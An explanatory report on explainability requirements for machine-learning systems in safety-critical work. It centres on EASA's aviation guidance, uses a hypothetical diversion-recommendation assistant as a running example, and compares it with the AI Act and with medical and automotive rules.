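# Explainability requirements for machine-learning systems in safety-critical operation

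## What an explanation requirement is and whom it serves

An explainability requirement obliges a machine-learning system to give the people who depend on it usable information about how it arrives at its outputs. A regulator, a customer or a design team may set the requirement. Machine-learning programs are hard to understand because an algorithm fits their parameters to examples and nobody writes their rules by hand. This is tolerable in a film recommender but much less so in a cockpit, a control room or an operating theatre. Aviation has the most detailed published requirements, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) offers non-binding guidance to companies seeking approval for such systems. A proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) put out for comment until August 2026, adds further AI techniques and more autonomous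 systems.

A hypothetical cockpit assistant recommends an airport when a flight cannot continue to its destination. It uses a learned model to predict landing distance, the length of runway an aircraft uses between crossing the threshold and stopping. The model's inputs are the aircraft's weight, the wind, the temperature and the condition of the runway. For each airport within reach, the assistant subtracts the predicted distance from the runway length and weighs that margin against the extra flying time. In this example, two airports are within reach. Airport A is close by, with a wet 2,200-metre runway and a predicted landing distance of 1,950 metres. Airport B is 25 minutes further away, with a dry 3,000-metre runway and a predicted landing distance of 1,600 metres. The assistant recommends B, and the pilot makes the decision.

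In this example the pilot is the operator, meaning the person who uses the output while doing the job. EASA calls this person the "end user"; in aviation law "operator" usually means the airline. The assistant is at Level 1B on EASA's scale, where a system helps a person choose but takes no action itself. EASA gives a diversion assistant as an example of this level. Level 1B is also the lowest level at which EASA wants explanations designed specifically for the operator. At the level below, where a system only improves the pilot's perception, EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient.

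### Why a learned model resists the usual method

An older assistant would compute landing distance from tables and formulas, and engineers would develop it from written requirements. They would turn the pilot's need to know whether the aircraft can stop into a system requirement, then into software requirements (such as multiplying the dry distance by a given factor when the runway is wet), and then into code. A reviewer can check which requirement a line of code serves and find the code and tests that satisfy each requirement. A line that serves no requirement is suspect. EASA calls this discipline development assurance, which means planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

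When a system includes a learned model, engineers cannot trace the system's requirements all the way down to the implementation. The training algorithm compares the model's predictions with recorded landings and adjusts thousands of numbers until the error is small. Those numbers include the effect of a wet runway, but no single number corresponds to a sentence in a specification. Engineers can still write requirements for the model as a whole and test it against them, for instance that its error should stay under 100 metres in 99 per cent of landings within stated conditions, but they cannot derive the numbers inside the model from those requirements. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the behaviour of such systems "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

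EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which shifts scrutiny to whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and to evidence that the model performs well on inputs it did not meet in training. EASA concedes that the inner design of a complex model, such as a neural network, may still not be transparent enough, and it wants explainability methods to help with this. It also calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides. That seems right, because a clear account of why the model produced 1,600 metres is of little use to a pilot if nobody has established that its figures are reliable.

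### What counts as a requirement

A requirement states what must be true of a system, in a form that somebody can check. Following the industry's development standard, EASA says a correct requirement should be unambiguous, verifiable, unique, consistent with the others and necessary to the set. "The assistant shall be explainable" is ambiguous, because two reviewers could watch the same display and reasonably disagree about whether it complies. A tester could quickly check a more specific requirement, such as "With each recommendation the assistant shall show the runway margin at the recommended airport and at every other airport within reach."

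Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification establishes that an item meets its requirements, in this case that the assistant shows the margins. Validation establishes that the requirements are the right ones, in this case that pilots need the margins to judge a diversion. A display can therefore pass verification in full even if the requirement it meets is useless. (Validation also has other meanings in related fields. Structural engineers use the word for comparing a model with measured data, and machine-learning developers call the examples they use for tuning a model a "validation data set".) Certification is the authority's formal finding that a product complies with the rules that apply to it.

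A requirement also differs from a technique, which is a way of producing explanations. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an input that most influenced an output. A company that writes "the system shall display a saliency map" into its specification has chosen a technique without stating what the map must get right, so a misleading map would comply. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) proposes describing what an application needs from its explanations before asking which learning methods can supply it. EASA's objectives also put the need before the method.

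Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations that give the true reason for a decision from those that only fit it. They point out that many explanations can fit a decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. When a service robot surprises its owner, they would accept an explanation that is merely plausible, and might even prefer it if the owner finds it easier to believe. For forensic work and legal compliance, they want the true reason. The pilot is an ordinary user of the system but also needs the true reason. Someone deciding whether to overrule a recommendation needs the reasons that produced it, because only those reasons can expose a fault.

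### EASA's definition, condition by condition

EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to give people information on how an AI application produces its results. An explanation is one piece of such information. The definition requires the information to be understandable, reliable and relevant, with an appropriate level of detail and appropriate timing.

An explanation is understandable if the recipient perceives it correctly, grasps it in the context of the task and can act on it. "The wet surface adds 350 metres" would meet this standard in a cockpit, but "Runway-condition attribution 0.31" would not, even if both came from the same calculation.

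Of the five conditions EASA sets for an explanation, it develops reliability the least. Its glossary defines reliability for equipment, as the probability of working without failure for a given time, which hardly fits a sentence on a display. The objectives for operators appear to use "validity" instead, but EASA writes only that the company should ensure the validity of each explanation. It suggests no means of compliance for this objective, as it does for those covering the other four conditions. Yet those conditions are worth little without this one, because an explanation could be clear, pertinent, brief and prompt but wrongly attribute 350 metres to the wet surface when they came from a tailwind.

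EASA treats information as relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. The pilot can use the 250-metre margin at Airport A to judge why the assistant passed over that airport, but cannot use the number of layers in the neural network to do so.

The level of detail in an explanation depends on the operator's expertise, the situation and how far the operator already trusts the system. EASA describes a trade-off between long explanations, which take attention that a busy crew may not have, and terse ones, which may not help the crew understand what the system is doing.

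An explanation can be given before, during or after a decision. A pilot can read reasons with an hour of fuel left but not seconds before touchdown, and EASA accepts that a real-time explanation brings no benefit in a time-critical situation.

The definition uses "appropriate" twice without giving a figure, so it is not yet a requirement in the sense above. EASA likewise writes that explainability has to be "operationalised" before anyone can assess it. The company has to specify the time in seconds, the items on the display and the assumptions about the crew.

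The related terms "transparency" and "interpretability" cause trouble because EASA uses both but defines neither in its glossary. Transparency is best used to mean that somebody can inspect the model, its data and its development records. Interpretability means that a competent person can follow the model's computation from input to output, as with a short decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions). Explainability concerns the explanation a person actually receives. As Sheh and Monteath point out, anyone with access to a neural network can print out all its weights and activations, which is as transparent as a model gets, yet for all but trivial problems the printout explains nothing to anybody. Conversely, a network whose computation no one can follow might still come with a well-tested statement of which change in the wind would alter its recommendation.

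### Four audiences and two views

Whether an explanation meets the five conditions depends on who receives it. EASA distinguishes four groups: those who develop a system, those who approve it, those who work with it, and those who later analyse what it did.

Developers look for the model's errors, kinds of input it handles badly, and biases it has learned from the data. Suppose every landing in the training data came from a temperate climate. An explanation of the model might reveal that temperature hardly affects the prediction, which a test on more landings from the same airports would not show. The engineers would then know to collect data on landings in hotter places.

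Certifiers need grounds for expecting good behaviour in cases that nobody tested. In the opinion paper *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue that certification on performance alone leaves failure modes and biases poorly understood, and that explanations can show whether a model relies on physically meaningful features. For example, a heavier aircraft needs more runway to land, other things equal, so a predicted landing distance that fell as weight rose would be a warning sign. Vinuesa and colleagues also caution that after-the-fact justifications can create a false sense of understanding. A certifier who accepts an explanation as evidence therefore also needs evidence that the explanation is accurate.

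After an accident or incident, investigators want to reconstruct what the model received, what it put out and what the crew did next. They can do so only if a recorder captured the data at the time, and EASA has a separate objective for recording it (EXP-09).

Operators want less in-depth explanations. According to EASA, they need to trust the system, anticipate what it will do, and understand its decisions. However, as EASA notes, an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not, and should not, raise the pilot's trust in the system.

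EASA groups developers, certifiers and investigators under development explainability (in full, "development & post-ops" explainability) because they all want detailed insight into the model's inner workings. Operational explainability is the equivalent for operators. A person's group depends on their task, not their job title. A maintenance engineer who uses a learned model to find cracks in a wing is an operator, while one who examines the cockpit assistant after a fault belongs with the developers, certifiers and investigators.

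EASA's first two explainability objectives concern development explainability. Under EXP-01, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should list everyone other than the operators who needs explainability at any stage of the system's life. The list should give their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, along with any assumptions about their training and qualifications. Under EXP-02, the applicant should characterise what each of them needs to support development and learning assurance. EASA expects those needs to serve at least three goals: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting bias left in the model, and ensuring the absence of unintended behaviour.

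For the invented assistant, one entry might name the performance engineer, who knows aerodynamics but not neural networks and needs to see how the prediction responds to each input over its full range. Another might name the authority's software specialist, who needs evidence that no combination of permitted inputs yields an absurdly short distance. The pilot appears on neither list. EASA covers operators under a separate objective, EXP-10, which has the applicant characterise the need for explanation for each output. EXP-01 and EXP-02 do not specify how much explanation is enough. Because the applicant drafts both the list and the needs, much depends on how critically the authority reviews them.

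### The whole model or a single output

An explanation can describe the whole model or a single output. "Predicted distance rises with weight over the permitted range, and a wet surface adds between 10 and 25 per cent" describes the model, whereas "Of the 1,950 metres at Airport A, 350 come from the wet surface" describes an output. Neither kind can replace the other, because a pattern that holds on average may not hold for a particular landing, and a correct explanation of one landing gives no assurance about the next.

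EASA intends whole-model explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators, and regards explanations of single outputs as potentially useful to everyone, since they can be simpler. But operators can also receive whole-model explanations in simplified form. EASA counts what pilots learn in training about how a system works as "latent explainability", which they use in flight to interpret what the system does.

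EASA's labels also need care, because it pairs "local", meaning about one output, with "post hoc". Sheh and Monteath call an explanation "post-hoc" if somebody or something reconstructed it from outside, without drawing on the decision process itself. Such a reconstruction can cover one output or attempt to cover the entire model.

### What the pilot needs to know

The pilot has perhaps a minute to accept or reject a recommendation for Airport B. In that time, the pilot needs to know whether the model applies to the current situation, why it recommended that airport, and how certain the prediction is.

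The model applies only within its operational design domain (ODD), the specified operating conditions for which its developers designed it and showed its performance. If there were slush on the runway at B, and the developers had never included slush in those conditions, the model could still return a number that looked like any other.

The 1,600 metres come from the model, but the choice of B also depends on the assistant giving more weight to a longer margin than to a shorter flight. Even a perfect explanation of the landing-distance prediction would leave out that weighting.

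How certain the predictions are can change the decision even when the predictions stay the same. The margin at A is 250 metres. If the prediction is accurate to within 50 metres, a pilot with a sick passenger could choose A. If it can be wrong by 300 metres, the aircraft might not stop on the runway.

EASA's definition emphasizes how results come about, so it best fits the question about reasons. EASA addresses the other two questions through further objectives on monitoring whether inputs stay inside the ODD (EXP-05) and on indicating confidence in an output (EXP-04). Applicability comes first for the pilot, because on a runway outside the ODD there are no grounds for relying on the model's prediction, no matter how good the reasons look or how high the stated confidence is.

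## Who requires explanations, and whether safety needs them

In autumn 2026, no aviation rule written for machine learning in Europe or the United States would have stopped a company from building the diversion assistant so that it gave the pilot no information about its limits, reasons or confidence. EASA might well have refused to approve it anyway, because the agency had already published what it expects to see. The documents that call for explanations vary greatly in legal force, and they differ on who should receive an explanation and whether it must include reasons.

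### Aviation guidance and the rules meant to follow it

The European Commission adopts binding aviation regulations. EASA issues specifications, guidance material and "acceptable means of compliance", which describe one way of meeting a regulation but let a company propose another. The concept papers rank below all of these. Until formal rules exist, EASA offers Issue 02 as an early view of what it is likely to ask for in every field of aviation it regulates.

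EASA can still give that advice force in a single project by including it in a Certification Review Item, a document in which the authority and an applicant settle how a product will comply where the existing rules fall short. If such an item for the diversion assistant contained the explainability objectives, the manufacturer would have to meet them or persuade EASA to accept something else.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a proposal open to public comment. EASA describes the NPA as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers learned systems that assist people or work alongside them. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* lists its areas of focus as AI assurance, human factors and ethics. If EASA keeps the arrangement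 of Issue 02, development explainability falls under AI assurance and operational explainability under human factors.

Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show EASA also moving people's interaction with an AI system from the ethics assessment to the explainability objectives, and over-reliance to human factors. Telling a pilot that a figure comes from a learned model would then presumably count as part of explaining it. Moving over-reliance makes sense too, since whether a tired crew accepts a bad recommendation depends more on cockpit design and training than on ethics.

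None of this was final by September 2026. Comments on the proposal closed in March, and on 10 September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed it as awaiting responses to those comments. A second NPA, planned for 2026, had not yet appeared. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that this second proposal will "link the generic regulatory framework to existing aviation regulations". That link matters because a specification for trustworthy AI has little effect on a manufacturer until a regulation, such as one on aircraft design, makes it the standard to meet. EASA has several regulations to work through, including those on pilot licensing, air traffic controllers, aerodromes, ground equipment and drone airspace, according to its terms of reference for the rulemaking task.

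Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA released on 3 June 2026, goes beyond this rulemaking. It covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and penalties, and symbolic AI, which draws inferences from stored facts and rules. It also covers systems that act with little or no human supervision. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to its opening chapters, EASA keeps the division between operational and development explainability. The larger change for explanation comes from the new kinds of supervision, because the system may have a person watching from a distance, or nobody at all, in place of a pilot. The comment period ended on 12 August 2026. EASA calls this the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

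Companies have objectives but no approved ways of meeting them. Werner's *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for EASA's learning-assurance concepts. An industry standard, ED-324, should fill part of the gap. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, was aiming to finish it in December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026).

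Companies are already developing products before the paperwork is finished. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named systems that warn of a runway overrun as a likely first application. Such systems are very similar to the landing-distance model in the diversion assistant. One of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026 was even more similar to the assistant. AVweb describes it as a cockpit system from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says it intends crews to be able to trace the software's reasoning, and that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

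### The AI Act reaches the cockpit indirectly

The AI Act is binding law, and two of its articles concern explanation to operators. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make its operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital or an airline. The instructions for use must describe the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider has tested, and the known circumstances that may lead to risks. They must also describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

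Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output when they should. This comes close to what the pilot needs, but neither article explicitly requires a system to give the reason for each output. A provider might comply by documenting the system's limits well, training its users and giving them a reliable way to switch it off.

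Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a separate right to ask the deployer for an explanation of the system's role. This right would help a rejected job applicant but not a passenger on the diverted flight, because the list of uses it covers does not include aviation products.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules. According to *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment, policing and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products that already have their own EU legislation.

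Even then, the Act will treat medical devices and aviation differently. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act applies the full high-risk regime directly to one group of regulated products, which includes medical devices. For another group, which includes motor vehicles, railways and civil aviation, it relies on each sector's legislation to bring in the AI requirements. For aviation, Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the law under which EASA works, so that when the Commission adopts rules about AI safety components it must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, "into account". The Omnibus also concerns this link between the two laws, since the title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) names the Basic Regulation alongside the AI Act.

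The phrase "taking into account" leaves EASA and the Commission room to adapt. They cannot ignore human oversight, but they can express it as an objective about margins and runway conditions, in language a cockpit designer can use. The phrase also means that the date from which the diversion assistant must provide explanations depends on when the aviation rules are in place, and is not fixed at 2 August 2028.

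### Other authorities and other industries

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap is a plan for the agency's own work and lists no explainability objectives for companies. As one of its guiding principles, the FAA proposes to distinguish "learned" systems, whose training ended before they entered service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. An explanation that engineers have checked may no longer be true of a learning system after it changes. The FAA also wants to avoid personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it, whereas EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming".

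Medical regulators have been more explicit about information for users. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British medicines regulator issued joint, non-binding guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. The intended audience includes clinicians, patients and the administrators who decide whether to buy the device.

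One provision on explanation in American law has real consequences. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician need not rely primarily on it. Congress thus treated a reviewable explanation as a reason for less regulatory scrutiny, which should worry anyone who thinks testing matters more than explaining.

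For road vehicles the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full international standard. It is valid for three years, and ISO may extend it once before having to convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. Use is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. Manufacturers and suppliers who follow the specification present an argument, with evidence, that the AI parts of a vehicle are acceptably safe. A safety assessor reads that argument, and the driver may never see any of it.

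Classification societies, the private bodies that set technical rules for ships and inspect them, have started to write their own guidance on machine learning, though shipping has no equivalent of the EASA papers. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), known as NI692, is a guidance note with recommendations for assessing such systems. The applicant describes the conditions in which the system may operate, its degraded states, and the fall-back when it leaves those conditions. The note has a chapter on human oversight. It excludes language models and the integration of a learned model into a larger system. The second exclusion is awkward because on a ship's bridge, as in the diversion assistant, the prediction usually feeds some further calculation, and the operator sees only the final result.

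Danish Standards' *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), the Danish edition of an international technical specification for use across industries, describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives that different stakeholders may have. It helps a company that already knows what it has to explain.

| Instrument | Status in autumn 2026 | Who has to act | What they explain, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
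| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance; EASA can apply it to a single project | Companies seeking approval | Limits, reasons and confidence, to operators; the model in depth, to engineers, certifiers and investigators |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft, awaiting responses to comments | Companies seeking approval, once a second proposal links it to aviation regulations | Explainability as part of AI trustworthiness |
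| Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed | Companies seeking approval, including for advanced automation | The same two kinds of explanation, with new forms of oversight |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems; in aviation, through sector rules | Capabilities, accuracy and risks, to deployers and overseers; output "where applicable" |
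| FAA roadmap | Agency plan | The FAA itself | No set explanation for operators |
| Medical-device transparency principles | Voluntary | Device manufacturers | Use, performance and, "when available", logic, to clinicians, patients and others |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Vehicle makers and suppliers | A safety argument, to assessors |
| NI692 | Guidance note | Providers and deployers of ship systems | Operating context, risks and oversight, to the classification society |

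Nearly all of these instruments call for a statement of what the system is for and how well it performs. They are much less firm about requiring reasons for its outputs. The AI Act and the medical principles both make that requirement conditional, while EASA expects an applicant to consider whether each output that matters to the operator's task needs an explanation. EASA's guidance is therefore the most demanding of the group on explanation, which is the hardest requirement to satisfy, but its legal force is among the weakest.

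### What EASA asks depends on what the person does

EASA requires different explanations for different systems. It sorts systems into levels by the human's role, and the diversion assistant would pass through every level if its manufacturer kept automating more of the work.

At Level 0, the software processes information in the background and has no direct contact with an operator. At Level 1A, somebody uses the result. The assistant would be at this level if it only drew the predicted stopping point on a map of the runway. Recommending Airport B puts it at Level 1B, where the special guidance on operator explanations starts. The map only gives the pilot more information to consider, whereas a recommendation depends on how the assistant weighed several factors, which the pilot cannot see without help.

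Level 2 systems can decide and act by themselves while a human oversees them. For example, the assistant might load the route to B and start the turn unless the pilot objects. At Level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, it does so to meet a goal the pilot has set. At Level 2B, collaboration, the pilot and the system share the goal and must maintain a shared understanding of the situation, which requires more than one explanation attached to one recommendation. If the pilot hears from the ground that the runway at A is drying, the assistant needs that information, and the pilot needs to know how it affects the assistant's assessment.

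Level 3A leaves a person in a supervisory role, often at another location, to step in when the system raises an alert. Explaining the situation to this supervisor is difficult because they have not been following the flight, so they need more background than a pilot would and probably have less time to read it. At Level 3B no human is involved in the operation, so there is no operator to receive an explanation. Engineers and investigators still need explanations, and the recorded data matter more because no crew can say afterwards what happened.

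The demand for operator explanation therefore rises with automation up to a point and then disappears. This makes sense if explanation is meant to equip a person for a job rather than to offset danger, since a system that flies alone is hardly safer than one that makes suggestions. EASA addresses danger separately through the assurance level, which rises with the harm a failure could cause and determines how closely the authority examines the design and testing. EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system.

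The proposed replacement for the operator at Level 3B is open to challenge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposal for "delegated oversight", in which an independent technical system emulates a human supervisor, and presents it as a way to satisfy Article 14. But Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons. EASA has some freedom because aviation rules need only take the article into account, but it will have to argue that a second machine achieves what the legislators wanted from a person.

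### The argument for explaining to operators

The argument for requiring explanations at Levels 1B and 2 is that the assistant will sometimes recommend the wrong airport, and the pilot makes the decision in order to catch those errors. To tell wrong recommendations from right ones, the pilot needs some knowledge of the model's limits, its reasons in this case and how certain the prediction is. An explanation can supply all three, so according to this argument a safe system must provide one.

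If the assistant recommends diverting to Airport B and shows that it assumed a dry runway, a pilot who has just heard a report of heavy rain there can see that the 1,600-metre figure no longer holds. The pilot could not have seen this mistake from the recommendation alone. The argument for explanations is strongest here because the explanation shows an input that the pilot can check.

Each step has a weak point. A human may not be needed to catch the errors if a second system can compare the runway report with the model's input and automatically reject the recommendation. Even if a pilot is needed, they may not need the model's reasons, because they can check its recommendation independently against the airline's landing tables. If the tables give 2,100 metres where the model gives 1,600, that difference alone is good cause to distrust the model. The explanation may also be inaccurate, or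 the pilot may read it and still accept a bad recommendation. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

EASA accepts a similar independent check for AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. It says that such a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The verifier doesn't have to understand the tool, as long as they can catch its errors.

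Explanations also have a cost that the argument leaves out, because they can persuade people to reject good advice. Suppose that the assistant gives 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. Pilots who accept everything follow all 10. Now add explanations that lead pilots to reject 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of the right ones. They avoid 6 errors and discard about 20 sound recommendations. In general, write *e* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* for the share of wrong outputs that pilots reject thanks to the explanation, and *f* for the share of right outputs they reject because of it. If *W* is the loss from following a wrong output and *R* the loss from rejecting a right one, explanations reduce the expected loss when

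*e × h × W > (1 − e) × f × R.*

With these invented figures, following a wrong recommendation has to be at least 3.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one. It may or may not be. A pilot who wrongly rejects A in favour of B loses 25 minutes, while one who wrongly rejects B in favour of A gives up 1,150 metres of runway margin.

If the model improves until only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and pilots respond to explanations as before, the ratio must exceed 33. So an explanation that helped with a mediocre model can do net harm with a good one, unless it also gets better at distinguishing the rare errors from correct recommendations.

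### Whether testing can do the job instead

Two papers from medicine go further and hold that tested performance matters more than explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because experience and trials showed that it worked. Knowledge of causes in medicine is often incomplete, and treatments with a convincing theory behind them have turned out useless or harmful. London concluded that where causal knowledge is this shaky, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy. He argued that regulators should limit each system to the specific tasks for which it has been shown to work.

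In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that the available methods can help developers audit a model but rarely help a clinician decide whether to trust it about one patient. In one of their examples, a heat map over a chest X-ray may show that a region of the lung influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but not what about that region mattered. The clinician has to guess the rest, and is likely to guess something that makes the diagnosis look reasonable. They advised against requiring explainability for clinical use and recommended thorough validation, including tests at hospitals that were not involved in developing the model.

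Both papers can be reconciled with EASA's guidance. London's restriction to validated tasks is close to an operational design domain, and a clinician or pilot has to know about the restriction to respect it. Error rates from validation can inform a statement of confidence. The critics mainly dispute the value of giving reasons for a single output. A regulator could accept their arguments in full and still require the assistant to report that slush is outside its limits, or that its prediction may be off by 300 metres.

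One reply in favour of giving reasons is that test results describe many cases, while the operator faces a single one. A model with an error below 100 metres in 99 per cent of landings will still be further out in the remaining 1 per cent, and the pilot would like to know whether tonight's landing is one of those. This is a fair complaint about validation, but it supports the case for explanation only if the pilot can use the explanation to identify such landings. A list of influential inputs may look much the same whether the prediction is 20 metres out or 400. The explanation helped in the earlier example of heavy rain at B because the pilot had a fact that the model lacked. Reasons are less useful when the operator has no information that the system lacks.

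Testing alone also cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent test cases, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below *p* only when (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which for small *p* means that *n* must be about 3/*p*. To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000, they need about 3,000 cases without an error. The target for failures that would destroy a large passenger aircraft is around one in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without such a failure. These calculations hold only if the test cases resemble future flights. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over an entire large input space.

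One response to the limits of testing is formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a model has a stated property for every input in a range. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The limits of testing therefore show that a certifier needs some further kind of evidence, but not that it has to be an explanation, still less one that the pilot has to receive.

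A well-known medical case gives the better argument for inspecting how a model works. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how models trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more intensively, often in intensive care, and so more of them survived. A model that used this pattern to send asthmatics home could have killed some of them, yet it would have scored well on further records from the same hospitals. The team could see the rule because one of their models was readable. Cynthia Rudin draws the lesson that high-stakes decisions should use readable models in the first place. London could answer that the model's accuracy in predicting deaths never validated it for the different task of deciding whom to admit. That is correct, but somebody has to notice that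 the tasks differ, and the team noticed by reading the model. They were developers, whom Ghassemi and her colleagues also expect to benefit from such methods.

London's analogy with aspirin is weaker for aviation than for medicine because it relies on medicine's patchy knowledge of causes. Engineers understand fairly well how weight, wind and a wet surface affect an aircraft's stopping distance. A pilot or certifier can therefore recognise a physically absurd reason, which makes reasons more informative than they would be for a psychiatric drug. Explanations may be easier to judge in aviation than in any other field. But pilots can also check the prediction against tables based on the same physics, even if the model explains nothing, so this may be one of the tasks where explanations are easiest to do without.

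What I­ think decides the matter is how the manufacturer argues that the system is safe.

Suppose the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and the safety assessment counts on pilots to catch nine of every ten errors. Then 1 recommendation in 10,000 is wrong and goes uncaught. To show that the model alone achieves that rate, the company would need about 30,000 error-free test cases, instead of the 3,000 needed to show a rate of 1 in 1,000. If it relies on pilots to avoid the extra testing, it needs evidence from trials that they catch nine in ten errors, including trials on cases where the model is wrong for reasons that would also mislead a person.

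A manufacturer that names the pilot as a safeguard therefore has to give the pilot the information needed to catch the assistant's errors. Depending on what the trials find, that may be the reasons for a recommendation, or just the runway condition the model assumed and a second figure from the landing tables. If the manufacturer can show instead that the assistant is safe even when pilots accept every recommendation, London and Ghassemi's group are right that testing is enough. A requirement to give reasons would then need a justification other than the safety of that flight, such as accident investigation or the pilot's legal responsibility for the decision.

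## What an explanation says and how it is shown

To catch an AI assistant's errors, a pilot needs accurate information in a form they can take in while busy. The content of an explanation is what it claims about the model, its output or its limits. Its presentation is the form, level of detail, channel and timing of those claims. Getting only one of these right can still leave the pilot unable to judge a recommendation.

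Suppose the assistant recommends Airport B and gives a page of reasons. The page correctly lists how much each input added to the predicted landing distances, how the assistant weighed runway margin against flying time, and where each weather report came from. But it runs to 400 words, which takes 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and the pilot has only a minute. The pilot never reaches the one fact that matters tonight, which is near the bottom: the report of a dry runway at B is three hours old.

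Now suppose the designers replace the page with a single line in large type that reads "B: longer runway margin". A pilot can read that in a second, and B does have the longer margin, 1,400 metres against 250. On this flight, however, the assistant had dropped A because an out-of-date notice listed A's runway as closed, and it never compared the margins. If the display had given the real reason, a pilot who had just heard another aircraft land at A would have spotted the mistake.

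A better layout would not have corrected the false reason, and checking the long page against the model's calculations would have found no errors. Pilots' opinions are a particularly poor guide to an explanation's content because, as Sheh and Monteath point out, end users may be unable to tell an explanation drawn from the decision process from one reconstructed afterwards.

### EASA's objectives under the two heads

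Most of EASA's objectives fall mainly on one side of this division, although EASA does not make the division itself. Under EXP-10, which comes before it, the applicant decides which outputs need explaining. The assistant needs to give reasons for its recommendation and the inputs behind each predicted distance. The flying time to B comes from an ordinary navigation calculation, so the company could argue that it needs no explanation.

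EXP-12 covers the relevance of an explanation's content. EASA gives six examples of the kinds of information an explanation could contain, but an applicant does not have to supply them all.

| Possible content | What the diversion assistant might state |
|---|---|
| Goal | It looks for the best balance of runway margin and flying time |
| Training context | Its training data covered dry and wet runways, but not slush |
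| Reasoning in this case | The wet surface adds 350 metres at A |
| Contextual elements | It considered weight, wind, temperature and runway condition |
| Trade-off | 1,150 metres of extra margin at B outweighed 25 minutes of extra flying |
| Data sources | The runway condition at B comes from the airport's report of 14:05 |

Some of these items are more useful in the cockpit than others. The contextual elements help because the pilot can notice what is missing from them, such as a sick passenger. For data sources, EASA gives the example of two pilots who need to know they are using the same weather information, since sources differ in their values and reliability. The training context mostly belongs in a manual, unless it is relevant to the runway ahead. EXP-17, on the validity of explanations, also concerns content.

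Under EXP-11, explanations should be in a clear and unambiguous form, which is mainly a matter of presentation. But the claim itself can also be ambiguous in a way that formatting can't fix. For example, a pilot could take "margin 250 m" to mean the distance left over either before or after adding the safety factor that airlines apply to landing distances.

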